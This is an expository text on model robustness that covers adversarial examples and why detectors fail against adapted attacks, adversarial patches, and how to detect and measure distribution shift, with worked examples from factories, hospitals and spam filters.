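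Whether a robust model's lower accuracy on clean images is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Ordinary models are usually almost never accurate under attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model also gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model in the first row is more accurate overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. Few applications face attacks that often, but a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, so a loss function should account for that difference in harm.

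These figures apply only to the permitted changes in the first column. Talluri tested state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change and found a 23.5-point gap between their average and worst-case accuracy.

### Detectors and adapted attacks

If a model can't classify adversarial inputs correctly, it might at least flag them and decline to answer. The difficulty is that an attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search. With a detector score s and alarm threshold τ, the attacker now needs a δ that satisfies three conditions:

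f(x + δ) ≠ y, s(x + δ) ≤ τ and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The extra condition rules out some, but often not all, of the changes that would have fooled the classifier. A detector for thermos flasks doesn't have this problem, because customers don't redesign their flasks to evade it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its developers trained it but can't access the trained detector. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. With adapted attacks, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

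One of these detectors shows how misleading a test with a fixed attack can be. Its developers added a class for adversarial inputs to a handwritten-digit classifier and trained it on examples of them. The detector caught 98.5% of adversarial inputs from an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the extended classifier directly, they succeeded every time. The average change needed, measured by the 2-norm, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

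Detectors often look for a statistical trait that adversarial inputs are supposed to share. Carlini and Wagner concluded that such traits belonged to particular attacks rather than to adversarial inputs in general. Their experiments don't prove that every detector must fail, and researchers kept proposing new ones. Feature squeezing detects adversarial inputs by comparing the model's answers before and after simplifying the image. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a stronger attack defeated this method in 2018.

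Adapting an attack to a new defence used to require an expert, so some weak defences went unbroken for longer than they should have. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could do this work, given the code of published defences and the papers describing them. Talluri reports success rates of up to 75% on simplified defences but no more than 21% on the real code. AI agents have become far better at programming since those results from early 2025, so developers should now expect adapted attacks to be easy to produce.

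### From detecting to classifying

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) explains more generally why strong detectors are so hard to build. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could turn it into a robust classifier, although a very slow one.

Let g be a model that returns either a label or a rejection. It is robust with detection on an input x at distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. The requirement on x rules out a model that rejects everything. From g, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers, as follows:

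1. Given an input z, which an attacker may have altered, run g. If g returns a label, return the same label.
2. If g rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that g accepts, and return its label. If there is none, guess.

If g is robust with detection on x at distance ε, this classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z. The search around z must find at least one accepted input, because g accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. Any accepted input w that the search finds is also within ε/2 of z. By the triangle inequality, w is within ε of x, so g must label it correctly. The classifier therefore makes no more errors at distance ε/2 than g makes at distance ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

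Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be used to build a detector, which rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then every input within ε/2 of the altered input has that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, which is a contradiction. The drawback of this detector is that it also rejects ordinary inputs on which the classifier isn't robust.

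Detection is therefore easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change. Tramèr used this to check the published claims for 14 detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly missed at most 19% of adversarial inputs and raised false alarms on at most 20% of ordinary ones, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of ordinary images. In the worst case, where these errors never overlap, the system would be robust on 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of images, for changes with a 2-norm of up to 4. The construction would turn it into a classifier with 56% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any then known, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most developers had tested only fixed attacks.

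The proof assumes that the distance between inputs obeys the triangle inequality and that the classifier has unlimited time to search. With a neural network, the search is intractable, so the construction doesn't yield a practical classifier. Tramèr admits that a good detector might therefore exist even if no good fast classifier does. But he argues that a shortage of training data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. Certified results support his argument. The best certified detector he found was robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and the best certified classifier was robust on 39% at 4/255.

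No one yet knows whether a fast version of the construction exists. The result also doesn't rule out detectors that use information the attacker can't easily change. Glass is heavier than plastic, so a deposit machine that weighed each container could reject the bottle with the sticker even if the pattern fooled the camera.

### Patches, altered labels and hard photographs

The standard problem covers small changes that don't alter the right answer, but attackers don't have to respect either limit. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, 2017) describes printed stickers that make a classifier ignore everything else in the picture. With one on a table, the classifier classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The sticker is easy to see and changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model that is robust in the standard sense may still fail. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) extends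 the idea to traffic signs, using plain black or white stickers in the same place on every sign.

A patch is an adversarial input because someone designed it to make the model fail. To cover patches, the definition must permit any change within a region of limited size and none outside it. *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a certified defence for this threat model. A sticker has to work on many bottles under varying light, so its designer maximises the average loss over many photographs instead of the loss on one. This is harder than tailoring a change to each photograph, but other people can then copy the sticker and use it without understanding the model.

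Tramèr's proof doesn't carry over to patches, because patch size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding a small patch to the top left corner of a photograph and then another to the bottom right makes two small changes, but the smallest single patch that covers both is almost as big as the photograph.

Small changes can also alter the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A model that still answers "3" is wrong, but the standard test counts it as robust. The researchers also tested a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit, some with a program and some by hand. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the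 program's digits and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the certified accuracy was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same even where the right answer had changed.

The same problem affects the CIFAR-10 results. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images, which gives a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then tried to classify those altered images, and the researchers judged from the results that 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class. Without these, robust accuracy rises to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.5%. The researchers estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. They predict that larger models and more data will stop improving robust accuracy at close to the same level. Three people from the research team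 are a very small sample, and the estimate assumes that people would get every image right that the model did. But it suggests that a score of 100% on this benchmark would be a bad sign, because the model would be giving some images labels that people no longer recognise in them.

If altering an input changes its correct answer, the input should count as adversarial only if the model gets the new answer wrong. To apply this rule, testers have to ask people to label the altered images, because no simple norm can identify where the correct answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that perfectly matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

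Some unaltered photographs fool models. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), researchers downloaded photographs of things in ImageNet's classes and kept 7,500 that standard ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. People recognise about 90% of them correctly, according to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026). These images count as adversarial inputs for the classifiers used to select them, because the researchers searched for inputs that those classifiers got wrong. The standard problem doesn't apply, though, because they searched existing photographs instead of possible changes δ to an original x.

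Whether an input is adversarial depends on how it reached the model, which can't be determined from the pixels alone. If a customer took one of the same photographs and gave it to the same classifier, it would be an ordinary input that the classifier gets wrong. The selection also limits what a score on such a collection means. The ResNet-50 classifiers used for the selection score zero on it by construction, and would even if they were right on 99% of all photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the images are hard for other models too, but a low score from one of those models is evidence that it shares weaknesses with the ResNet-50 classifiers, not an estimate of its accuracy in use.

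## Distribution shift

Suppose the scratch detector judges 99% of blue parts correctly but only 60% of red ones. With the usual mix of 80% blue parts and 20% red, its expected accuracy is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%.

Then a large customer changes its colours, and the mix reverses:

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 60% = 67.8%.

Accuracy has fallen by 23.4 points because the parts the model judges badly have become more common. The model is the same, and nobody has tampered with the parts. Every part looks like parts from the original test, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would flag none of them.

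A distribution shift is a difference between P, the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers in the test data, and Q, the joint distribution in use. Many papers, including *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), compare Q with the distribution of the training data instead, but the advertised accuracy is measured on the test data.

Distribution shift is a change in a population of inputs, so no single input can be shifted. One red part is no evidence of a change, because a fifth of the old production was red. Eight red parts in a batch of ten are strong evidence, because fewer than one batch in 10,000 would contain that many under the old mix.

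### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution can be split into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Writing q for the same quantities in use, each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), how often each input occurs | p(y \| x) | The factory paints more parts red |
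| Label shift | p(y), how often each answer is right | p(x \| y) | A worn roller scratches more parts, but the scratches look as they did before |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x), the right answer for a given input | p(x), in the pure case | A buyer starts accepting hairline marks that used to count as scratches |

The kinds of shift overlap. When more parts are scratched, more photographs show scratches, so a label shift also changes p(x). If the label can be determined with certainty from every photograph, p(y | x) stays the same and the label shift is also a covariate shift.

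The difference matters for ambiguous photographs. Suppose a faint line appears on half of all scratched parts and, because of dust, on 5% of intact ones. If 10% of parts are scratched, a part with a faint line is scratched with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or 53%. If only 2% are scratched, the probability is 17%, so the best guess changes from "scratched" to "intact" even though scratches and dust look the same as before. This is a change in p(y | x), but it is clearer to use "concept shift" only for changes in p(y | x) that don't result from a change in how often each answer occurs.

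Developers who confuse the kinds of shift can make a model's estimates worse. If more faint lines appear because the factory has become dustier, but the developers conclude that scratches are more common, they will raise the model's estimated probabilities when they should lower them. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which this kind of confusion led to corrections that worsened the model's probabilities.

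### Where shifts come from

Data can shift over time even when a model stays in one place. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions lighting, user behaviour and ageing sensors, and gives the stock market as an example of concept shift, since the relations a model has learned there can suddenly stop holding. A less obvious example comes from medicine. If doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient, a model can learn that patients with a test result are at higher risk. If the hospital then starts ordering the test for everyone, having a result no longer indicates higher risk.

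Moving a model to a new place can have similar effects. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to rely on peculiarities of particular hospitals and performed very differently elsewhere. Changing an instrument can also affect performance, as with the deposit machine's new camera. Schweighofer and colleagues mention chemical measurement systems that need recalibrating whenever someone changes the experimental set-up.

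The way examples are selected for a dataset can create a shift between populations that look matched. When ImageNet's test set was rebuilt, the builders used the share of about ten crowd workers who accepted a photograph's label to estimate how easy it was to recognise, then chose new photographs whose scores matched the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping two piles of coins ten times each, where one pile is rigged to always land heads and the other is fair. The fair coins that land heads all ten times match the rigged coins, but only half of them will land heads on the next flip. Similarly, some of the new photographs had matched the old ones by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones.

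Finally, a model's own outputs can cause a shift. Suppose a hospital's model warns that 100 patients will need intensive care, and 60 of them would need it without further treatment. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent 30 of the 60 cases, so the records show that only 30 of the 100 warnings came true. The model looks less accurate because staff acted on its warnings, and retraining it on these records would lower its risk estimates for similar patients. Kopanitsa notes that clinicians' responses to a model can influence both its later inputs and the outcomes used to judge it.

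### Detecting a shift

A foreman could notice the change in the scratch detector's parts by counting colours. Usually, though, nobody knows in advance which property will change, and a photograph contains far too many numbers to compare one by one. Summary statistics are not enough, because very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend compressing the inputs first and then testing for a difference:

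1. Set aside a batch of inputs from the application domain and collect a second batch from use. Neither needs labels.
2. Compress each input into a short list of numbers. One option is to use the probabilities that the classifier gives each class, which for the deposit machine means three numbers per photograph.
3. For each of these numbers, compare the batches with a two-sample test, which calculates how surprising the difference would be if both came from the same distribution.
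4. Apply the Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

A common choice for the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of a batch with values of at most z. The test uses the largest gap between the two batches:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

Suppose each batch has 100 photographs. In the old batch, 40% have a glass-bottle probability of at most 0.3, and in the new one 60% do. If no other value of z gives a larger gap, Z is 0.2. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3.7% of the time. This is significant for a single test at the 5% level, but with three tests the threshold is 1.7%, so there is no alarm. Chance would produce a gap of at least 0.25 about 0.4% of the time, so a gap of 0.25 would trigger an alarm.

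Kernel tests compare all the numbers at once. They use a function k that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches.

If both batches come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar between batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could get by chance, testers pool the inputs and repeatedly split them at random into two batches, redoing the calculation each time.

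Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways of detecting shift, each pairing a compression method with a statistical test, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotated images, adversarial changes and the removal of some of the zeros, usually varying the strength of the shift and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all). The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's class probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Training a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones worked poorly on small batches, detecting 21% of shifts from 100 images.

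The averages cover shifts with very different detection rates. The best method detected strong noise in 63% of runs with 100 images, but missed faint noise in 90% of runs even with 10,000. It detected the removal of zeros, a label shift, in only 7% of runs with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. A supermarket that sees a few hundred bottles a day might therefore take weeks to notice a moderate change in what customers bring in.

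Compression can also hide a shift completely. If the scratch detector is as confident about red parts as about blue ones, and labels the same share of each colour as scratched, its probabilities may look the same before and after the mix changes, even though its accuracy has fallen to 67.8%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist but suspect they are rare when nobody is trying to cause them.

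Researchers have since improved the kernel tests. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend a 2020 method that trains the compression step to make shifts as easy as possible to detect. They also mention successors from 2023 and 2024 that combine several kernels and need less computation.

The best way to detect a shift still depends on the data. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. In their comparison, the classifier's outputs worked best with a kernel test. They found no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but when they tested 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

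Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Someone who runs a new test every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Some work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with one euro and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. A test that raises an alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitoring lasts. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Prinster and colleagues developed a version in 2025 that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones.

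### Harmful and harmless shifts

Two-sample tests show whether inputs have changed, but an operator wants to know whether performance has. A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than the tolerance or, if the requirement is a floor, below that floor. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests easily detected the change, but the classifier was equally accurate on both sets. With enough data, a good test will also detect differences that no user cares about. The same researchers found one between the original training and test images of handwritten digits, which were supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

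Schweighofer and colleagues describe a case in which a distribution shift is guaranteed to be harmless. If a model meets its minimum requirement in every subgroup, and only the proportions of the subgroups change, it will still meet the requirement overall, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component. Suppose an improved scratch detector is 99% accurate on blue parts and 90% on red. If the mix changes from 80% blue to 80% red, its accuracy falls from 97.2% to 91.8%, which is still above a floor of 90%. But if the requirement is a maximum drop of 5 points, the same shift is harmful, because accuracy falls by 5.4 points.

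Measuring how much the inputs have changed is a poor substitute for measuring performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such measures as only weakly correlated with actual losses, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises ordinary shift detectors for raising false alarms about harmless shifts.

Labelling a few new inputs is often the best remedy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with those that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every input. However, if only a tenth of the inputs have changed, the model's accuracy on that tenth may be terrible while its overall accuracy is still acceptable. A random sample is therefore safer for deciding whether the model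 still meets its requirement.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the running risk, which is the model's average risk since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when it is too far above the original risk. Harmless shifts don't trigger the alarm, but the average responds slowly after a long period of monitoring. If a model has an error rate of 2% for 100 days and 20% for the next ten, its running risk is only 3.6%.

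### Why concept shift can be invisible

Some harmful shifts are impossible to detect without labels. In two hypothetical worlds, the factory makes exactly the same parts and photographs them in the same way, but the buyer rejects parts with hairline marks in the first world, as in the original test, and accepts them in the second. If 10% of parts have only hairline marks, and the scratch detector flags all of these and is 95% accurate on everything else, its accuracy is 95.5% in the first world and 85.5% in the second.

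Now take any shift detector that sees only photographs. Both worlds have the same p(x), so every possible batch of photographs is equally likely in both. Whether the detector raises an alarm depends only on the batch and perhaps on some random numbers, so the probability of an alarm is also the same:

Pr(alarm in the second world) = Pr(alarm in the first world).

If the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it therefore has a 5% chance of detecting that the right answers have changed. Raising alarms at random 5% of the time, without using the photographs, would work just as well. Using a bigger batch or a better algorithm doesn't improve the chance of detection.

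*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to prove a limit for models that return a set of possible labels. More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of how often each input occurs, but no information about their labels. The proof does not rule out methods that assume some link between the old and new distributions, because such an assumption can exclude one of the two worlds in advance.

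Concept shifts often come with changes in the inputs. A hospital that changes its treatment rules may also change which tests it orders, and a shift detector could flag that. When the buyer changes the rules about hairline marks, the photographs don't change, so the factory has to learn about the new rules from the buyer.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are often late or expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled inputs. Every such method relies on an assumption about the shift.

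If it is a covariate shift, developers can reweight the old test results. Because p(y | x) is unchanged,

R_Q(f) = E[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P and w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Suppose the original test of the scratch detector covered 800 blue parts, with 8 errors, and 200 red parts, with 80 errors. After the mix reverses, blue parts are a quarter as common as before and red parts are four times as common. The weighted error rate is (8 × 0.25 + 80 × 4) / 1,000 = 32.2%, which gives the correct accuracy, 67.8%. Reweighting fails if the factory starts making green parts, because the test contains none. It also fails if the buyer changes the definition of a scratch.

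If the shift is a label shift, developers can use the model's answers to estimate how common each class has become. Suppose another scratch detector flags 90% of scratched parts and 5% of intact ones. If a share π of parts is scratched, it flags 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) of all parts. In the test, π was 10% and the detector flagged 13.5%. Now it flags 22%, which implies that π has risen to 20% and that accuracy is still 94%. But dust could have caused the same increase. If π is still 10% and the detector now mistakes dust for scratches on 14.4% of intact parts, it also flags 22%, but its accuracy is only 86%. Because the detector flags the same share of parts in both cases, developers can conclude that accuracy is still 94% only if they assume label shift.

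Other methods use the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes one that uses labelled data from before the shift to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of inputs above it matches the model's accuracy. The share of new inputs above that threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy. If 98% of the deposit machine's test photographs were above the threshold and 93% of the new camera's photographs are, the estimate is 93%, compared with a true accuracy of 91%. In the paper's experiments, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence is related to correctness in roughly the same way after the shift, so it would miss the change in colours if the scratch detector were equally confident whatever the colour.

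Garg and colleagues also prove that, in general, determining a model's accuracy on the new distribution is as hard as finding the best possible model for it. The two problems are related because anyone who could measure every model's accuracy without labels could find the best one by changing a model's answer for one kind of input at a time, keeping each change that raised accuracy, until no change helped.

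Comparing models offers a more limited guarantee. If two models disagree on 20% of inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. This holds for any shift, as long as each input has a single right answer. However, disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and models that agree may be making the same mistakes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* bases its monitoring on disagreement, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

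### How large the drops are

The rebuilt ImageNet test set gives an unusually clean measurement. Recht and colleagues split the increase in a model's error rate into three parts. If S is the old test set and S′ the new one,

R_S′ − R_S = (R_P − R_S) + (R_Q − R_P) + (R_S′ − R_Q).

The first term measures how much years of tuning had inflated the old score, the second the effect of the shift, and the third the sampling error in the new set. Tuning and sampling error explain little of the drop, so most of it comes from the shift, including the part of the shift that noisy matching of photographs introduced.

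The losses were also very regular. In percentage points, a model's accuracy on the new images was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

The most accurate model on the original test scored 82.9% there. The line predicts 71.8% on the new images, and the model scored 72.2%, so its effective robustness was only 0.4 points. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models recovered almost exactly their old accuracy, so a change in how people cleaned the data was enough to produce or remove a drop of more than ten points.

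*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. The table shows how standard models of the time performed on four of them.

| Task | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospitals in the training data, then a new one | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Training that included the new fields, then training without them | 63.3% | 49.6% |
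| Completing computer code | Similar projects, then new ones | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Recognising toxic comments | Average, then the worst-served demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The comparisons differ because a simple drop in performance can partly reflect harder test inputs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to count. Koh and colleagues therefore trained one model on European fields only and another on a mixture that included the new North American fields, and tested both in North America. The 13.7-point gap between them is the part of the loss that better training data could have prevented. A farmer deciding whether to trust the model cares about the whole loss, including the part due to denser wheat. The tumour figure is a simple drop, so some of the 22.9 points may be due to harder slides.

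The figures for toxic comments resemble those for the scratch detector, since the model would be 56.0% accurate if every comment came from the group it handles worst. WILDS is evidence that real shifts can cause large drops in performance, but not that they usually do, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets whose shifts caused no large drop, such as road scenes from different locations.

The Toronto hospitals provide examples of both kinds. Two of them replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, and Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Updating the model after each detected shift reportedly raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not updating it. That gain is surprisingly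 large because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, which is barely better than guessing at best.

Kopanitsa followed four systems in clinical use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. Besides AUROC, he measured calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

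| System predicts | AUROC before use | AUROC after six months | Slope before use | Slope in first six months | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

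The drops in AUROC are much smaller than most of those in WILDS, and for the outpatient system the drop could be due to chance. Calibration worsened sooner than AUROC. In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis systems still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their estimated risks were already unreliable, which matters when staff act on every patient whose estimated risk is above a fixed threshold. Someone who monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late, especially since confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks to reach the records.

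Missing and delayed inputs were associated with worse calibration more consistently than changes in patients' age or sex were. Hospitals can measure both without waiting for outcomes, so they may be useful warnings even if such measures are weak predictors in general. Four systems at one organisation are too few to settle that. In a broader study, Vela and colleagues found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review that cites this figure, warns against reading it as the share of medical tools that will get worse.

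## How the three kinds differ and where they overlap

The deposit machine example includes one deviation of each kind: a thermos flask (an out-of-distribution input), a bottle with a sticker (an adversarial input) and a new camera (a distribution shift). The table compares the three kinds.

| | Out-of-distribution input | Adversarial input | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | Something turns up that the application domain excludes or makes very improbable | Someone searches for an input that the model gets wrong | The mix of inputs changes, or their right answers do |
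| Unit | One input | One input, paired with the model it fools | A population of inputs |
| Average or worst case | Average over the unfamiliar inputs that developers expect | Worst case over the changes that the threat model permits | Average over the new distribution |
| What reveals it | A score for how unfamiliar the input is | Attacks by testers before release; a detector only if attackers can't adapt to it | A test that compares batches, or new labels if the right answers have changed |
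| Right response | Decline if no label is right, otherwise answer correctly | Answer correctly despite the alteration, or decline | Nothing if performance holds up, otherwise retrain the model or restrict its use |

These are typical cases, and a deviation can belong in more than one column because each definition rests on a different property: low probability for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, someone's intent to make the model fail for adversarial inputs, and a changed population for distribution shift. These properties can combine in any way:

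| Case | Improbable input? | Someone trying to cause an error? | Changed population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smeared metal part, as rare as ever | Yes | No | No |
| The factory paints more parts red | No | No | Yes |
| One attacked input that is as probable as ordinary ones | No | Yes | Barely |
| One bottle with a sticker | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Spam disguised as parcel notices | No | Yes | Yes |
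| Customers start bringing in steel flasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hundreds of customers copy the sticker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only combination missing from the table is three times "no", which describes an ordinary input.

Researchers often blur these distinctions. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, found that researchers use "distribution shift", "out-of-distribution data" and "data outside the training set" as overlapping terms. According to Wang and colleagues, many studies use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for abnormal inputs in general, which can include attacks. Anyone who reads that a model has "OOD robustness" therefore has to check what the researchers tested.

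### Strange inputs, shifts and attacks on their own

A detector can flag inputs as out-of-distribution even when the distribution hasn't shifted. If 5% of normal inputs score below the detector's threshold, it will flag about 500 parts a day at a factory that makes 10,000 metal parts a day, even if production doesn't change.

The thermos flask is a less clear-cut case. If the reference distribution gives flasks a probability of zero, even one flask proves that the distribution in use is different. But suppose a share π of inputs comes from some other source A and the rest still come from P. Then

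R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = π × [R_A(f) − R_P(f)].

Under zero-one loss, the difference can't exceed π. If one item in 10,000 is a flask, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. This is strictly a distribution shift. A supermarket wouldn't retrain its model over such a small drop, but it still needs the machine to reject the flask.

The opposite case is the scratch detector whose accuracy fell from 91.2% to 67.8% when the factory started making mostly red parts. Every part looked familiar, so having the detector decline to answer on unfamiliar parts would not have helped.

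It is harder to say whether an attack can succeed with a probable input, and researchers have disagreed about whether attacked images leave the natural range of the data. *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) measured the likelihood of attacked images with a generative model and found that most lay in regions of low probability. This is plausible, because the changes often look like faint noise that real photographs don't contain.

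*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of adversarial inputs that are not out of distribution. A classifier has to decide which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on. One sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 1.3, and all points on a sphere are equally probable. The researchers trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points, then searched the spheres and found points that it misclassified. Even a perfect density model could not flag these points, because they are exactly as probable as the points on the same sphere that the network classifies correctly.

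Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found something similar with images, which are much more complex than spheres, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Standard attacks left the natural range of the data, but searches restricted to that range still found errors. They regard these as ordinary generalisation errors that random testing had missed. The two sides of the dispute are therefore largely compatible. Most attacked images are unusual because an attacker in the standard problem gains nothing by keeping them natural, but an attacker who has to get past a detector can look for natural ones.

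### Attackers who change a whole population

Suppose 40% of a company's incoming mail is spam. The company's filter catches 98% of the spam and delivers 99% of the legitimate mail, so it is 98.6% accurate. Parcel notices make up 2% of legitimate mail, and 0.1% of spam imitates them. The probability that a parcel notice is spam is then

(0.4 × 0.001) / (0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 3%,

so the filter sensibly delivers them. Spammers notice this and rewrite 30% of their messages as parcel notices. The filter's accuracy falls to about 87%, and the probability that a parcel notice is spam rises to 91%.

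Each rewritten message is an adversarial input, because someone wrote it to get past the filter. Together, the messages cause a concept shift, because the best answer for the same text has changed from "legitimate" to "spam". But they aren't out-of-distribution, since one message in 80 was already a parcel notice.

The company can respond as it would to any concept shift, by labelling new messages and retraining the filter. But spammers will then look for another disguise, whereas customers who buy more red parts don't react when the factory retrains its scratch detector. Freiesleben and Grote call an environment adversarial if it adapts strategically to the model and lowers its performance. By that definition, the company faces an adversarial environment even if no single spammer knows anything about its filter.

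Loan applicants can also adapt to a model, but they are not exactly attackers. Freiesleben and Grote describe strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get the classification they want, for example by making small financial transactions to raise their credit scores. In the simplest version, an applicant with features x presents the features x′ that maximise

b × f(x′) − c(x, x′),

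where f is 1 if the model grants the loan and 0 if it refuses, b is what the loan is worth to the applicant, and c is the cost of getting from x to x′.

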